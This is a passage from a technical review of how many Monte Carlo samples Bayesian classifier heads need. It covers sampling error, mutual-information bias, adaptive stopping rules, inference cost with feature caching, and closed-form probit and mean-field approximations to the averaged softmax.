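| Samples | Standard error of the confidence | Range that holds about 95% of estimates |
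|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.62 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.76 to 0.79 |

Exact averaging lowered the confidence by 0.105, from 0.88 to 0.775, so an error of 0.079 is about three quarters as large as the correction. With ten samples, about one run in twelve gives a confidence above 0.88, which wrongly suggests that averaging made the head more confident. With 100 samples, this almost never happens.

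The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Getting two standard errors down to 0.01 in this example would take about 2,500 samples, which is fairly many because the logit varies a lot. A probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 100 independent samples always keep the standard error at 0.05 or less. If the samples hardly differ, a few are enough.

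The formula assumes independent draws. Variational and Laplace heads provide them, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws are correlated, so the effective sample size has to replace $S$. Fixing the random seed gives the same input the same confidence every time, but it does not reduce the sampling error in that confidence.

Whether sampling error changes the predicted label depends on the gap between the top two classes, so no fixed $S$ suits both the binary example and the snowy photograph. In the binary example, a single draw favours the wrong class 16% of the time, because $z$ falls below zero that often. With ten draws, the average favours the wrong class well under 1% of the time. The snowy photograph needs far more draws because its top two classes are only 0.02 apart and each draw selects one of two heads that strongly disagree. With 100 draws, the estimate still wrongly ranks "dog" above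 "cat" about 30% of the time, and with 1,000 draws it does so about 7% of the time.

The number of classes affects how many draws are needed less than one might expect. Mucsányi and colleagues argue informally that the expected error, measured by the KL divergence between the exact average and the estimate, grows in proportion to the ratio of classes to samples. Their "samples" are individual class scores, so one draw for $K$ classes uses $K$ of them, and 10,000 scores give 1,000 draws with ten classes but only 10 with a thousand. By their argument, a thousand-class head therefore needs a hundred times as many scores as a ten-class head for the same expected error, but the same number of draws.

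At a fixed number of draws, the number of classes cancels out of their formula because, with more classes, there are more probabilities to estimate but each is smaller and has a smaller error. Extra classes therefore require more computation per draw, but not more draws. The argument assumes that the probability is spread fairly evenly over the classes and that their logits have similar means and variances, which is rarely true of a confident classifier.

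### Why disagreement takes more samples than confidence

Telling disagreement from a blurry picture requires a measure that compares the samples with each other. One option is the variance of a class probability across samples. The more common choice is mutual information, which compares two entropies:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

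Here $p^{(s)}$ is the list of probabilities from sample $s$. The entropy $H$ is 0 for a prediction that gives one class all the probability and $\ln K$ for one that gives all $K$ classes the same probability. If every sample gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero, even for a blurry image. If each sample gives one class a high probability but that class varies between samples, the individual entropies are low and the entropy of the averaged probabilities is high, so the mutual information is high.

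With one sample, the averaged prediction is just that sample's prediction. The two entropy terms in the mutual information are then equal, so the mutual information is zero for every input, as is the variance across samples. A single random draw from a Bayesian head therefore cannot be used to detect disagreement, and its confidence is noisier than the confidence computed from the mean weights.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that mutual information from $S$ samples and $K$ classes cannot exceed $\ln(\min(K, S))$, so the limit rises slowly as samples are added. For a thousand-class head, the limit is 0.69 with two samples and 6.9 with a thousand or more.

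Well below this ceiling, small samples still make mutual information too low on average. The second term is an ordinary average of entropies, so it has no systematic error. The first term does, because entropy is a concave function: random errors in $\hat p$ lower its entropy more than they raise it. Christensen and colleagues give the exact size of the expected shortfall, which is the expected KL divergence of the estimated average from the true one,

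$$\mathrm{MI}_{\infty} - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{MI}_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, \bar p)\bigr].$$

For the binary example, numerical integration gives a true mutual information of 0.18. The expected estimate is 0 with one sample, 0.09 with two, 0.16 with ten and 0.17 with 100.

These values are close to $(S-1)/S$ times the true one, which is roughly what happens whenever the samples differ only a little. The shortfall shrinks the scores of all inputs by a similar factor, so it does not by itself change their ranking, but a cut-off chosen with 100 samples will flag too few inputs if the deployed head draws only five. It also makes comparisons unfair between methods that use different numbers of samples, because the one with more samples will appear to have more epistemic uncertainty.

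Christensen and colleagues warn that no single multiplier corrects the shortfall in every case. They use the jackknife, an old statistical method that recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn:

$$\mathrm{MI}_{\mathrm{JK}} = S\,\mathrm{MI}_S - \frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathrm{MI}_{-i}$$

$\mathrm{MI}_{-i}$ is the mutual information without sample $i$. If the shortfall is proportional to $1/S$, the two terms cancel it. With two samples, each leave-one-out value comes from a single sample and is zero, so the correction doubles the estimate. In the binary example this turns 0.09 into 0.17, which is close to the true value. The correction requires no extra samples. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), it made the average mutual information mostly flat as the number of samples grew, except when there were fewer samples than classes and the ceiling still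 limited the values.

No correction can recover a disagreement that the draws missed. Suppose each sample assigns probability 1 to one class. Five such samples can split over the classes in only seven ways (all five together, four against one, and so on). The mutual information is 0 if all five agree and 0.50 if four agree and one differs, with no possible value in between. With 100 such samples, one that differs from the rest gives 0.06. If one head in a hundred under the posterior would give a different answer, five draws will usually miss it and show no disagreement.

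Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) observed this difference between the two terms in a variational Bayesian network. They trained it on digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and also tested it on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. The average entropy of the samples, which they call softmax entropy, stayed stable as they drew more samples. The entropy of the average and the mutual information needed more samples to settle, especially for the clothing, as one would expect, since the samples' predictions differed most there. For their speed tests they used 30 samples and described this as the lower end of the workable range. Their network had random weights in every layer, so the number may not carry over to a Bayesian head, but the formula for the shortfall applies to both.

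More samples make the estimate of mutual information more precise but don't change what is being measured. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance". Even the exact value, which would require infinitely many samples, only describes how much predictions differ between settings of the weights.

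### Where test scores stop improving

Scores on a test set level off with far fewer samples than the confidence for a single input does. Accuracy changes only when sampling noise reverses a near tie. ECE averages confidence over all the inputs in a bin, so independent errors largely cancel. They don't cancel in NLL, because underestimating a probability raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. But the expected increase in NLL shrinks in proportion to $1/S$, not $1/\sqrt{S}$. If the averaged probabilities in the binary example are correct, sampling noise adds about 0.02 to the expected NLL with ten samples and about 0.002 with 100.

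The closest evidence for a Bayesian head comes from a last-layer Laplace approximation that Mucsányi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was 0.0120 with 10 samples, 0.0096 with 100 and 0.0102 with 1,000. The improvement from 10 to 100 samples was small, and the difference between 100 and 1,000 was well within the variation between training runs, so there was no sign of a benefit beyond 100 samples. Vellenga and colleagues' F1 scores with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo levelled off with even fewer samples.

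Li and colleagues tested different sample counts in networks that also had random weights in layers before the head. With ViT-Base, a large image network, they tried 10 to 100 samples on CIFAR-10, and performance levelled off at about 50. With small networks, they tried 100 to 50,000 samples on regression tasks and 100 to 25,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. The regression results levelled off at about 1,000 samples, as did the Laplace approximation's results on Fashion-MNIST.

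With mean-field variational inference on Fashion-MNIST, the NLL took 5,000 samples to level off, but it fell only from 2.13 to 2.11 after the first 1,000. Both values are poor, since a classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would score 2.30. Thousands of samples were probably needed here because the posterior fitted badly and its predictions were widely scattered. A well-fitted head should need far fewer.

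The standard error depends on how much the class probabilities vary across the posterior, which depends on the posterior approximation and the prior as well as on the network. These numbers therefore don't show that large networks need fewer samples because they are large. In practice, one can test whether $S$ is large enough for a given score by running the same validation set several times with different random seeds and checking that the score varies by less than the differences that matter.

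A number of samples that is enough for one purpose may be too small for another. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026) gives an example from forecasting, where a Bayesian network's predictions guide decisions about admitting computing jobs at 45 base stations. The number of samples hardly affected the accuracy of the network's central forecasts, but it did affect the reliability of its 95% intervals. For the most volatile stations, the share of outcomes inside the intervals varied over a range of 14.3 percentage points with 25 samples and 1.9 points with 1,000. Intervals depend on the tails of the distribution, which a small sample covers badly. The admission decisions were stable with 100 samples, so they evidently did not require such precise estimates of the tails.

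### Stopping when the decision is settled

Easy inputs need few samples and near ties need many, so a program could keep drawing samples for each input until the answer is clear. Deciding when to stop is difficult, however. An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the number of samples is fixed in advance. A program that recomputes the interval after every draw and stops as soon as the answer looks clear has many chances to stop on a fluke, so its actual error rate is higher.

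Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, solve this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of regions $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each draw, that satisfies

$$P\bigl(\bar p \in C_t \ \text{for every } t \ge 1\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that all of the regions contain the exact averaged prediction. This guarantee therefore holds no matter how often the program checks the regions or when it stops sampling.

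The regions come from a betting argument. For each candidate value $m$ of a class's averaged probability, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each draw that the sampled probabilities do not average to $m$. If $m$ is the true value, the bets are fair and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If $m$ is wrong, the wealth tends to grow. The interval for the class consists of the values of $m$ for which the wealth has not yet reached $1/\alpha$.

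With many classes, all the intervals have to hold at once. The simple solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ between the classes, so for 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.05$ the gambler must reach a wealth of 2,000 to rule out a value. Denoodt and Hess instead use a "bounding box" that pools the bets for all classes, so that money already won on the others lowers the wealth needed for each one. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) proves that this box always lies inside the Bonferroni region and takes the same amount of computation. The program shrinks the box further by keeping the tightest bounds found so far and by using the fact that probabilities sum to one. For example, if the lower bounds of the other classes add up to 0.7, the remaining class's probability can't be above 0.3.

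Each class $c$ now has a lower bound $L_c$ and an upper bound $U_c$. What counts as settled depends on what the user needs:

| Decision | Stop when | What then holds, with probability at least 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable class | the leader's $L$ is above every other class's $U$ | the label matches the exact averaged prediction |
| The full list of probabilities | every $L_c$ and $U_c$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate | every estimated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value |
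| Whether any class reaches probability $q$ | some $L_c$ is at least $q$, or every $U_c$ is below $q$ | the yes-or-no answer is correct |

The threshold rule is the natural choice for selective prediction. Denoodt and Hess tested only the class rule, so we don't yet know how many samples the other two would need in practice. The rule for the full list should need the most samples when $\varepsilon$ is small, because it requires precise estimates of the probabilities even when the label is obvious from the start.

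Their simulation had 500 inputs with three classes. For 65% of the inputs, the leading class had an average probability of 0.75. For the rest, the top two classes averaged 0.46 and 0.44. The program could draw up to 400 samples for each input, but in one easy case they plotted, it stopped after 13. It returned the correct leading class for all 500 inputs, but for about a fifth of them it reached the limit before it could confirm which class led, so those labels had no guarantee.

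The test on real images used a ResNet-18 with 79.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a Laplace approximation over all its weights. There is no exact averaged prediction, so Denoodt and Hess used the average of 1,000 separate samples as the reference. They ran 1,000 test images with a limit of 200 samples each. Updating the bounds is slow compared with a pass through this network, so the program checked them at only eight points, starting at 16 samples.

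| Samples per image | Same label as the reference | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 |
| 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 |
| adaptive, 48.6 on average | 99.8% | 0.253 |

The smallest fixed number of samples that matched the adaptive program's agreement with the reference was 136, and the adaptive program was 2.24 times faster. Half of the images needed no more than 24 samples. The rule settled 89.9% of the images, and all of their labels agreed with the reference. The other 101 images reached the limit of 200 samples without being settled, but 99 of their labels also matched the reference. For most unresolved images, then, the program had the reference label but could not confirm it. The bounds seem cautious, because the guarantee permits errors on up to 5% of inputs and no settled image had one.

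The comparison with 136 samples somewhat favors the method. The 99.8% target allows two disagreements in a thousand images, and a different random seed could easily change the number of samples needed to reach it. Thirty samples took half the time of the adaptive program and disagreed with the reference on 16 images. Whether avoiding 14 of those disagreements is worth doubling the time depends on the application.

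A prediction can also agree with the reference and still be wrong. The deterministic network misclassifies about a fifth of the test images, and if the Bayesian average makes the same mistakes, even a million samples won't correct them. The images on which 30 samples and 1,000 samples disagree are mostly near ties, and the 1,000-sample label will often be wrong on those too. The confidence sequence controls only the error from using a finite number of samples, so it can't detect a poor posterior approximation. It would select the class with the highest probability under that approximation, with the same guarantee.

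The savings would probably be smaller for a Bayesian head. Denoodt and Hess sampled the weights of the whole network, so every sample required a full pass of about 4 milliseconds, and cutting 136 passes to 49 saved a lot of time. Computing the bounds took 55 milliseconds per image, about as long as 13 passes. When only the head is random, the backbone runs only once and each further sample takes much less time, so computing the bounds could easily take longer than running the samples they save.

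## What each extra sample costs at inference

An extra posterior sample can take as much compute as another pass through the whole network, or almost none, depending on how much of the network the program reruns. Let $B$ be the compute for one backbone pass and $H$ the compute for one head pass, with $S$ still the number of samples. A deterministic network uses $B + H$ per input.

### Three ways to draw the samples

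The simplest program runs the whole network $S$ times and averages the results, which takes $S(B+H)$ compute. This works wherever the randomness is, but for a Bayesian head it repeats a lot of work, because the backbone has fixed weights and computes the same features for the same input every time.

With feature caching, the program runs the backbone once, keeps the features in memory and reruns only the head, drawing new weights for each sample. This reduces the compute for $S$ samples to $B + SH$, where $B$ is the compute for one backbone pass and $H$ is the compute for one head pass. The predictions have exactly the same distribution as if the whole network were rerun for each sample.

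For a linear head with Gaussian weights, logit sampling reduces computation further by drawing the logits directly instead of the weights. Computing the means and variances of the logits takes about two head passes if the weights are independent. With $C$ classes, the total is therefore $B + 2H$ plus a small amount for each of the $SC$ logits. A head with a hidden layer needs feature caching instead.

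In ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, one forward pass takes about 4.1 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The head turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, which takes only about 2 million of them.

| Samples | Full rerun | Feature caching | Logit sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times one pass | 0.4% more than one pass | 0.05% more |
| 100 | 100 times | 5% more | 0.05% more |
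| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 50% more | 0.07% more |

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit*, derive the saving from caching for networks with several heads. With a single head and $\alpha = H/B$, caching divides the arithmetic by

$$\frac{S(B+H)}{B+SH} = \frac{1+\alpha}{1/S + \alpha}.$$

For ResNet-50, $\alpha$ is about 0.0005, so caching reduces the arithmetic for 100 samples by a factor of 95. This factor can't exceed $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$, about 2,000 here, however many samples the program draws. Caching saves very little in a network whose head accounts for most of the arithmetic.

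These counts exclude random number generation. With feature caching, each sample of the ResNet-50 head needs about 2 million new weights, so 100 samples need 205 million random draws per image, compared with 100,000 for logit sampling. Drawing 100 heads once and reusing them for every image avoids the repeated draws, but the heads take up about 820 megabytes at four bytes per number, roughly eight times as much as the whole deterministic network. All images also share the same draws, so sampling errors don't cancel as well across a test set.

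### What logit sampling costs on a graphics processor

Mucsányi and colleagues report that drawing 1,000 logit samples adds about 7% to the time of a ResNet-50 pass. They timed the step from Gaussian logits to averaged probabilities on a graphics processor (GPU), for several batch sizes and numbers of samples:

| Images per batch | 1 sample | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
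| 32 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| 256 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

For a single image, nearly all of the extra time is fixed. One sample adds 5.4% to inference time and the next 999 add less than one percentage point, probably because starting each operation on the GPU takes longer than the operation itself. In large batches, this overhead is spread over many images, so the time depends much more on the number of samples. At 100 samples, which is often enough for test scores to level off, the extra time is about 1% in a large batch and 6% for a single image.

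Both figures are far above the 0.05% in the table of multiply-adds. Random draws and exponentials are slower than multiply-adds, and the GPU also has to move the samples in and out of memory. Sampling also adds proportionally more time in small networks, because their backbone pass is shorter. For a ResNet-26 with ten classes, 1,000 samples added 10.7% to the inference time for a single image.

Storing the samples takes memory in proportion to $SC$. A thousand samples of a thousand classes take 4 megabytes per image, or about a gigabyte for a batch of 256. A program can avoid most of this memory use by drawing the samples in small groups and keeping only running totals of the probabilities and entropies.

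The timings apply to logits that vary independently. If the posterior has covariances between classes, Mucsányi and colleagues give a running time of $O(SC + C^3)$ and memory use of $O(SC + C^2)$. The $C^2$ term comes from storing the covariance matrix, and the $C^3$ term comes from its Cholesky decomposition, which splits the matrix into a triangular factor and its transpose. Multiplying independent random numbers by the triangular factor gives them the right covariances. For 1,000 classes, the decomposition takes about 170 million multiply-adds per image, or 4% of a ResNet-50 pass. For 10,000 classes, it takes about 40 times as many multiply-adds as the ResNet-50 pass.

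The running-time formula omits the multiplication of each draw by the triangular factor, which takes about $C^2/2$ multiply-adds per sample. For 1,000 samples and 1,000 classes, that is half a billion multiply-adds, or 12% of the backbone pass and more than the decomposition itself. In the simplest Kronecker-factored posteriors, the logit covariance for every input is the same matrix multiplied by a different number, so the program can decompose that matrix once and rescale the triangular factor for each input.

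### Feature caching on a dedicated chip

The clearest measurements of caching come from hardware research. Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The networks use dropout for their randomness, and only in their last layers. The chip stores the input to the first random layer and reruns the network from there. Fan and colleagues timed three image networks, one image at a time, with and without this cache:

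| Network | Random layers | Samples | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | last one | 100 | 44.97 ms | 1.22 ms |
| VGG-11 | last one | 100 | 57.3 ms | 0.76 ms |
| LeNet-5 | last one | 100 | 14.38 ms | 13.73 ms |
| ResNet-18 | last two thirds | 50 | 22.48 ms | 18.90 ms |
| VGG-11 | last two thirds | 50 | 28.67 ms | 21.52 ms |

With only the last layer random, caching made ResNet-18 about 37 times faster and VGG-11 about 75 times faster. On ResNet-18, each sample took 0.45 ms without caching ($B + H$), and a hundred cached samples took 1.22 ms ($B + 100H$). Solving for $B$ and $H$ gives 0.44 ms for the backbone and 0.008 ms for the head. The caching formula then gives 0.47 ms for three samples and 0.50 ms for eight, which match the times Fan and colleagues measured.

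LeNet-5, a small 1990s network for reading handwritten digits, gained only 5% from caching. By the same calculation, it spends about 95% of its time in the last layer, so skipping the backbone saved little. Most modern classifiers are much more like ResNet-18 in this respect, although a small backbone with a very large number of classes could behave like LeNet-5.

### When the backbone itself is random

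Caching works only up to the first random layer, meaning one with dropout or random weights, because every later layer receives different inputs for each sample and has to run again. If the layers before that point require $B_1$ compute and the rest of the backbone requires $B_2$, the total is $B_1 + S(B_2 + H)$. In Fan and colleagues' tests with two thirds of the layers random, caching reduced running time by only 16% for ResNet-18 and 25% for VGG-11.

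When the randomness starts near the input, there are no useful intermediate results to store and reuse between samples. Liang and Sajedi (2020), in *Deep Bayesian U-Nets for Efficient, Robust and Reliable Post-Disaster Damage Localization*, trained a network to locate earthquake damage in a building from vibration data, with dropout before all of its main blocks. The time per earthquake record rose in proportion to the number of samples, from 0.34 ms for five to 6.29 ms for 100 and 12.48 ms for 200. The network is small enough that 200 samples are still practical.

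The same approach is much slower in a language model. *UAT-LITE* (2026) adds randomness to the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different words. A batch of 32 texts took 62.9 ms without sampling and 1,426.9 ms with ten samples, or 22.7 times as long. Each random pass therefore took more than twice as long as an ordinary pass, so $S(B+H)$ can underestimate the total when drawing and applying the randomness adds work. Temperature scaling added less than 1 ms. The paper recommends its method for offline work, or for the minority of inputs where the model's confidence is low or the stakes are high.

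Drawing the weights can take longer than using them. Klein and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 with random weights in every layer on a small ARM processor, drawing 30 samples. A single image took 29.1 seconds, a batch of ten took 42.0 and a batch of 100 took 155.1. These times fit a fixed time of about 28 seconds per batch plus 1.3 seconds per image. The images in a batch share each draw of the weights, so most of the fixed time was probably spent on drawing 11 million weights 30 times and on software overhead. A Bayesian head for ten classes on the same backbone would have only about 5,000 random weights, so the fixed time would nearly disappear.

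### Shorter waits do not mean less energy

In Klein and colleagues' test, larger batches reduced the average time per image from 29 seconds to 1.6 seconds. But the batch of 100 took 155 seconds to return any results. Batching is therefore better suited to processing an archive of images than to driver assistance, where the system handles one frame at a time.

A program can also batch samples instead of images by making $S$ copies of one input, or of its cached features, and processing them in parallel. A GPU often has spare capacity when it handles a single input, so ten copies may take much less than ten times as long, though they still require ten times as many multiply-adds. Parallel processing may save some energy because the GPU spends less time idle and can load any shared weights once, but the extra passes still use energy. Caching reduces both time and energy because it avoids repeated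 arithmetic.

The FPGA design that Fan and colleagues published in 2023 copies the cached features and either sends the copies through a single circuit one after another or gives each sample its own circuit. Latency rose with the number of samples on a single circuit but stayed almost flat with separate circuits, which took up more of the chip. They attribute the high power use of the design's input and output connections, about a fifth of the total, to running several circuits in parallel.

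In their comparison with other processors, a GPU was faster than the FPGA but used more energy. With three samples of LeNet-5, the GPU took 0.57 ms per image and the FPGA took 0.89 ms. The GPU drew 236 watts and the FPGA drew 4.6, so the GPU used about 0.134 joules per image, 33 times the FPGA's 0.004. The GPU ran a plain implementation, so optimizing it would probably narrow the energy gap.

Generating random numbers also requires hardware. In *Scale-Dropout*, Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2023) note that earlier chips for dropout typically had one random-number unit per neuron, which increases power use. Their method makes a single random choice for each layer (whether to apply its scaling factors), so one unit can serve the entire network. They report energy savings of more than 100 times over earlier designs, but the simpler randomness accounts for only part of this, because their design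 also stores weights as single bits and computes inside the memory. A small Bayesian head requires far fewer random choices to begin with.

### Ten samples in a dark-pattern detector

Muñoz and colleagues measured the overhead of a Bayesian head in a program that doesn't appear to use caching. Their dataset has 2,356 website texts, half of them manipulative "dark patterns" such as "Hurry! Only 2 left in stock", and they kept 20% for testing. They put three kinds of head on five language models: a dense (deterministic) head, a Bayesian head that made ten predictions for each text, and SNGP, which computes its uncertainty in a single pass.

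| Language model | Dense head | Bayesian head | SNGP head | Test emissions, dense | Test emissions, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27 ms | 280 ms | 30 ms | 0.030 g | 0.312 g |
| Mistral | 125 ms | 1,457 ms | 132 ms | 0.280 g | 2.836 g |
| Mamba | 70 ms | 659 ms | 59 ms | 0.063 g | 0.645 g |
| Nomic | 17 ms | 191 ms | 18 ms | 0.014 g | 0.156 g |
| Llama 2 | 150 ms | 1,711 ms | 155 ms | 0.266 g | 2.758 g |

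For every model, ten samples took 9 to 12 times as long as one deterministic prediction and caused 10 to 11 times the carbon dioxide emissions, which a software tool estimated in grams from the electricity used. Muñoz and colleagues report that SNGP used about 1.2% more energy on average. Training emissions with the Bayesian head ranged from 9% lower to 29% higher than with the dense head, so almost all of the extra emissions came from the repeated predictions.

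Muñoz and colleagues attribute this cost to the Bayesian head's need for multiple samples. A more specific cause is probably that their program reran the whole language model for each sample, even though only the head was random. They do not report this; it is an inference from their timings. With Mistral, each of the ten samples took 146 ms, which is longer than a complete deterministic pass. The head is far too small to explain that. It has about 4.2 million weights, and flipout roughly doubles the arithmetic, so ten samples need about 84 million multiply-adds. Mistral's backbone needs about 7 billion for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text.

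If the inference is right, feature caching would have removed most of the extra time and emissions without changing the distribution of the predictions. Even if each head pass took one millisecond, ten samples with Mistral would take about 135 ms instead of 1,457 ms. The tenfold increase would then come from how the program drew its samples, making it a poor guide to the time and emissions that a Bayesian head requires.

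### What the ten samples bought

The Bayesian head's accuracy does not clearly justify the extra samples. It was more accurate than the dense head with BERT and Nomic, equally accurate with Mistral, and less accurate with Mamba and Llama 2. Muñoz and colleagues report only one accuracy for each combination of model and head, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

The samples were more useful for finding errors. Muñoz and colleagues ranked the test texts by the variance of the ten predictions and reported accuracy in the most and least uncertain tenths, which contain 47 texts each. With BERT, accuracy was 74.5% in the most uncertain tenth and 100% in the least uncertain. Of those 47 most uncertain texts, then, 35 were right and 12 were wrong. BERT's overall accuracy of 96.8% implies about 15 errors in the whole test set, so a tenth of the texts held four fifths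 of the errors. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Language model | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, Bayesian | Bayesian errors, whole test set | Errors in the most uncertain 47 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.5% | 96.8% | about 15 | 12 |
| Nomic | 95.6% | 96.4% | about 17 | 12 |
| Mistral | 94.1% | 94.1% | about 28 | 15 |
| Mamba | 92.4% | 91.7% | about 39 | 17 |
| Llama 2 | 92.1% | 88.3% | about 55 | 17 |

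A random tenth of the texts would contain only one or two of BERT's errors and five or six of Llama 2's, so selecting texts by variance caught many more errors than chance with every model. If a person checked the 47 texts with the highest variance under BERT, the remaining 425 or so would contain about three errors, an accuracy of 99.3%. That is a substantial benefit when someone is able to check a tenth of the texts.

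The SNGP head took little compute, but its variance was a much worse guide to likely errors. With BERT, accuracy was 95.7% in both the most and the least uncertain tenth, so the ranking didn't separate likely errors from safe answers. A useful uncertainty measure should give lower accuracy in the most uncertain tenth, though Muñoz and colleagues describe the equal scores as exceptional stability. SNGP had the same problem with Nomic and Llama 2. With Mistral, its overall accuracy was only 61.7%, and it misclassified the lowest-variance texts more often than the highest-variance ones. Mamba was the only model with which higher variance went with lower accuracy.

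However, Muñoz and colleagues left out the most important comparison, which is whether the dense head's own confidence, which requires no samples, could find the errors. It might well have found them. Suppose the logit for every text varied by the same small amount $\tau$ between samples. The probability $p$ would then vary by about $p(1-p)\tau$, which is 0.25$\tau$ for a text at 0.5 and 0.05$\tau$ for a text at 0.95. Ranking texts by the variance of their probabilities would put the ones closest to 0.5 first, as ordinary confidence does. The ten samples add information only if the logit varies more for some texts than for others and those differences are related to errors.

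Ten samples also give a noisy ranking. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from ten draws is typically off by almost half its true value, so more samples might have moved a few more errors into the top tenth. With cached features, Muñoz and colleagues could have drawn 100 samples from the Mistral head using about an eighth of the arithmetic the backbone uses for a single token.

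## How to get the averaged prediction without sampling

With a linear head and Gaussian weights, the logits follow a Gaussian distribution that can be computed exactly. A program needs samples only to average the softmax over that distribution. Several methods replace this last step with a formula, or change the head so that a formula fits it better. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that Bayesian neural networks in general still have no broadly adopted substitute for sampling, but that some special cases do, including Bayesian last layers.

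### Two classes: the probit approximation

With two classes, only the difference $z$ between the logits matters. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the probit approximation to the averaged probability of the first class is

$$\bar p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma^2/8}}\right).$$

The numerator $\mu$ is the logit of the mean-weight prediction. The denominator is a square root that grows with the variance, so the probability moves towards 0.5 as the head becomes less certain. When the variance is zero, the denominator is 1 and the formula gives the mean-weight prediction.

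The constant $\pi/8$ comes from replacing the sigmoid with a similar curve whose average over a Gaussian input can be computed exactly. That curve is the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi(u)$, the probability that a standard normal draw $\epsilon$ is at most $u$. If $u$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that $\epsilon - u$ is at most zero. The difference $\epsilon - u$ is Gaussian with mean $-\mu$ and variance $1 + \sigma^2$, so the average is exactly $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. The rescaled curve $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,z)$ has the same slope at zero as the sigmoid, 1/4. The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with this rescaled $\Phi$, takes the exact average and converts the result back to a sigmoid.

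For the binary example with mean 2 and variance 4, the divisor is 1.60 and the probability is 0.777. The exact value is 0.775, so the formula is off by 0.002, whereas an average of 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.008. Without the conversion back to a sigmoid, the result would be 0.783. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that this conversion improves the approximation, possibly because the sigmoid has thicker tails than $\Phi$.

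The formula amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. The temperature depends on how tightly the training data constrained the logit, and in this example it is 1.60.

### Several classes: the mean-field softmax

The softmax probability of class $k$ depends on the differences between its logit and each of the others. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) rewrites it as a combination of sigmoids, one for each rival class, and averages each sigmoid as if the others did not exist. (This is the "mean-field" step, and it is the main source of error.) Applying the probit approximation to each one gives

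$$\bar p_k \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq k} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\mu_k - \mu_i}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_{ki}/8}}\right)}, \qquad v_{ki} = \Sigma_{kk} + \Sigma_{ii} - 2\Sigma_{ki},$$

where $v_{ki}$ is the variance of the difference $z_k - z_i$. With two classes this is the binary formula again. With more, the probabilities may not add up to one, so *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, normalises them.

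Cheaper variants leave out the covariance $\Sigma_{ki}$, or keep only $\Sigma_{kk}$, the variance of the class's own logit. The binary example shows what this can do. Suppose the two logits have means of 2 and 0 and a variance of 2 each:

| Correlation between the logits | Exact average | Own variance only | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.777 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.817 | 0.881 |

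If the logits rise and fall together, their difference is certain, so the confidence should not drop. The version that keeps only the class's own variance gives 0.817 in both cases.

Most software uses an even shorter form, which divides each logit by its own square root and applies softmax once:

$$\bar p \approx \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_k^2/8}}\right)$$

*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) uses this form to update a network's predictions as new data arrive. It is fast, but when the variances differ between classes, adding the same constant to every logit changes its prediction. This is an error, because such a shift does not change the softmax output. For two logits with means of 1 and 0 and variances of 4 and 0, the short form gives the first class a probability of 0.65, which is about right. If the means are 10 and 9 instead,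 it gives 0.06. The pairwise formula uses only the differences between logits, so it gives 0.65 both times. The short form is safe if all classes have similar variances.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the short form on CIFAR-10 with a last-layer Laplace head. Its ECE was 0.0121, about the same as with ten samples. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the mean KL divergence between its predictions and the average of 10,000 samples was 0.033, which is more than the error of 0.02 that ten samples cause in the binary example.

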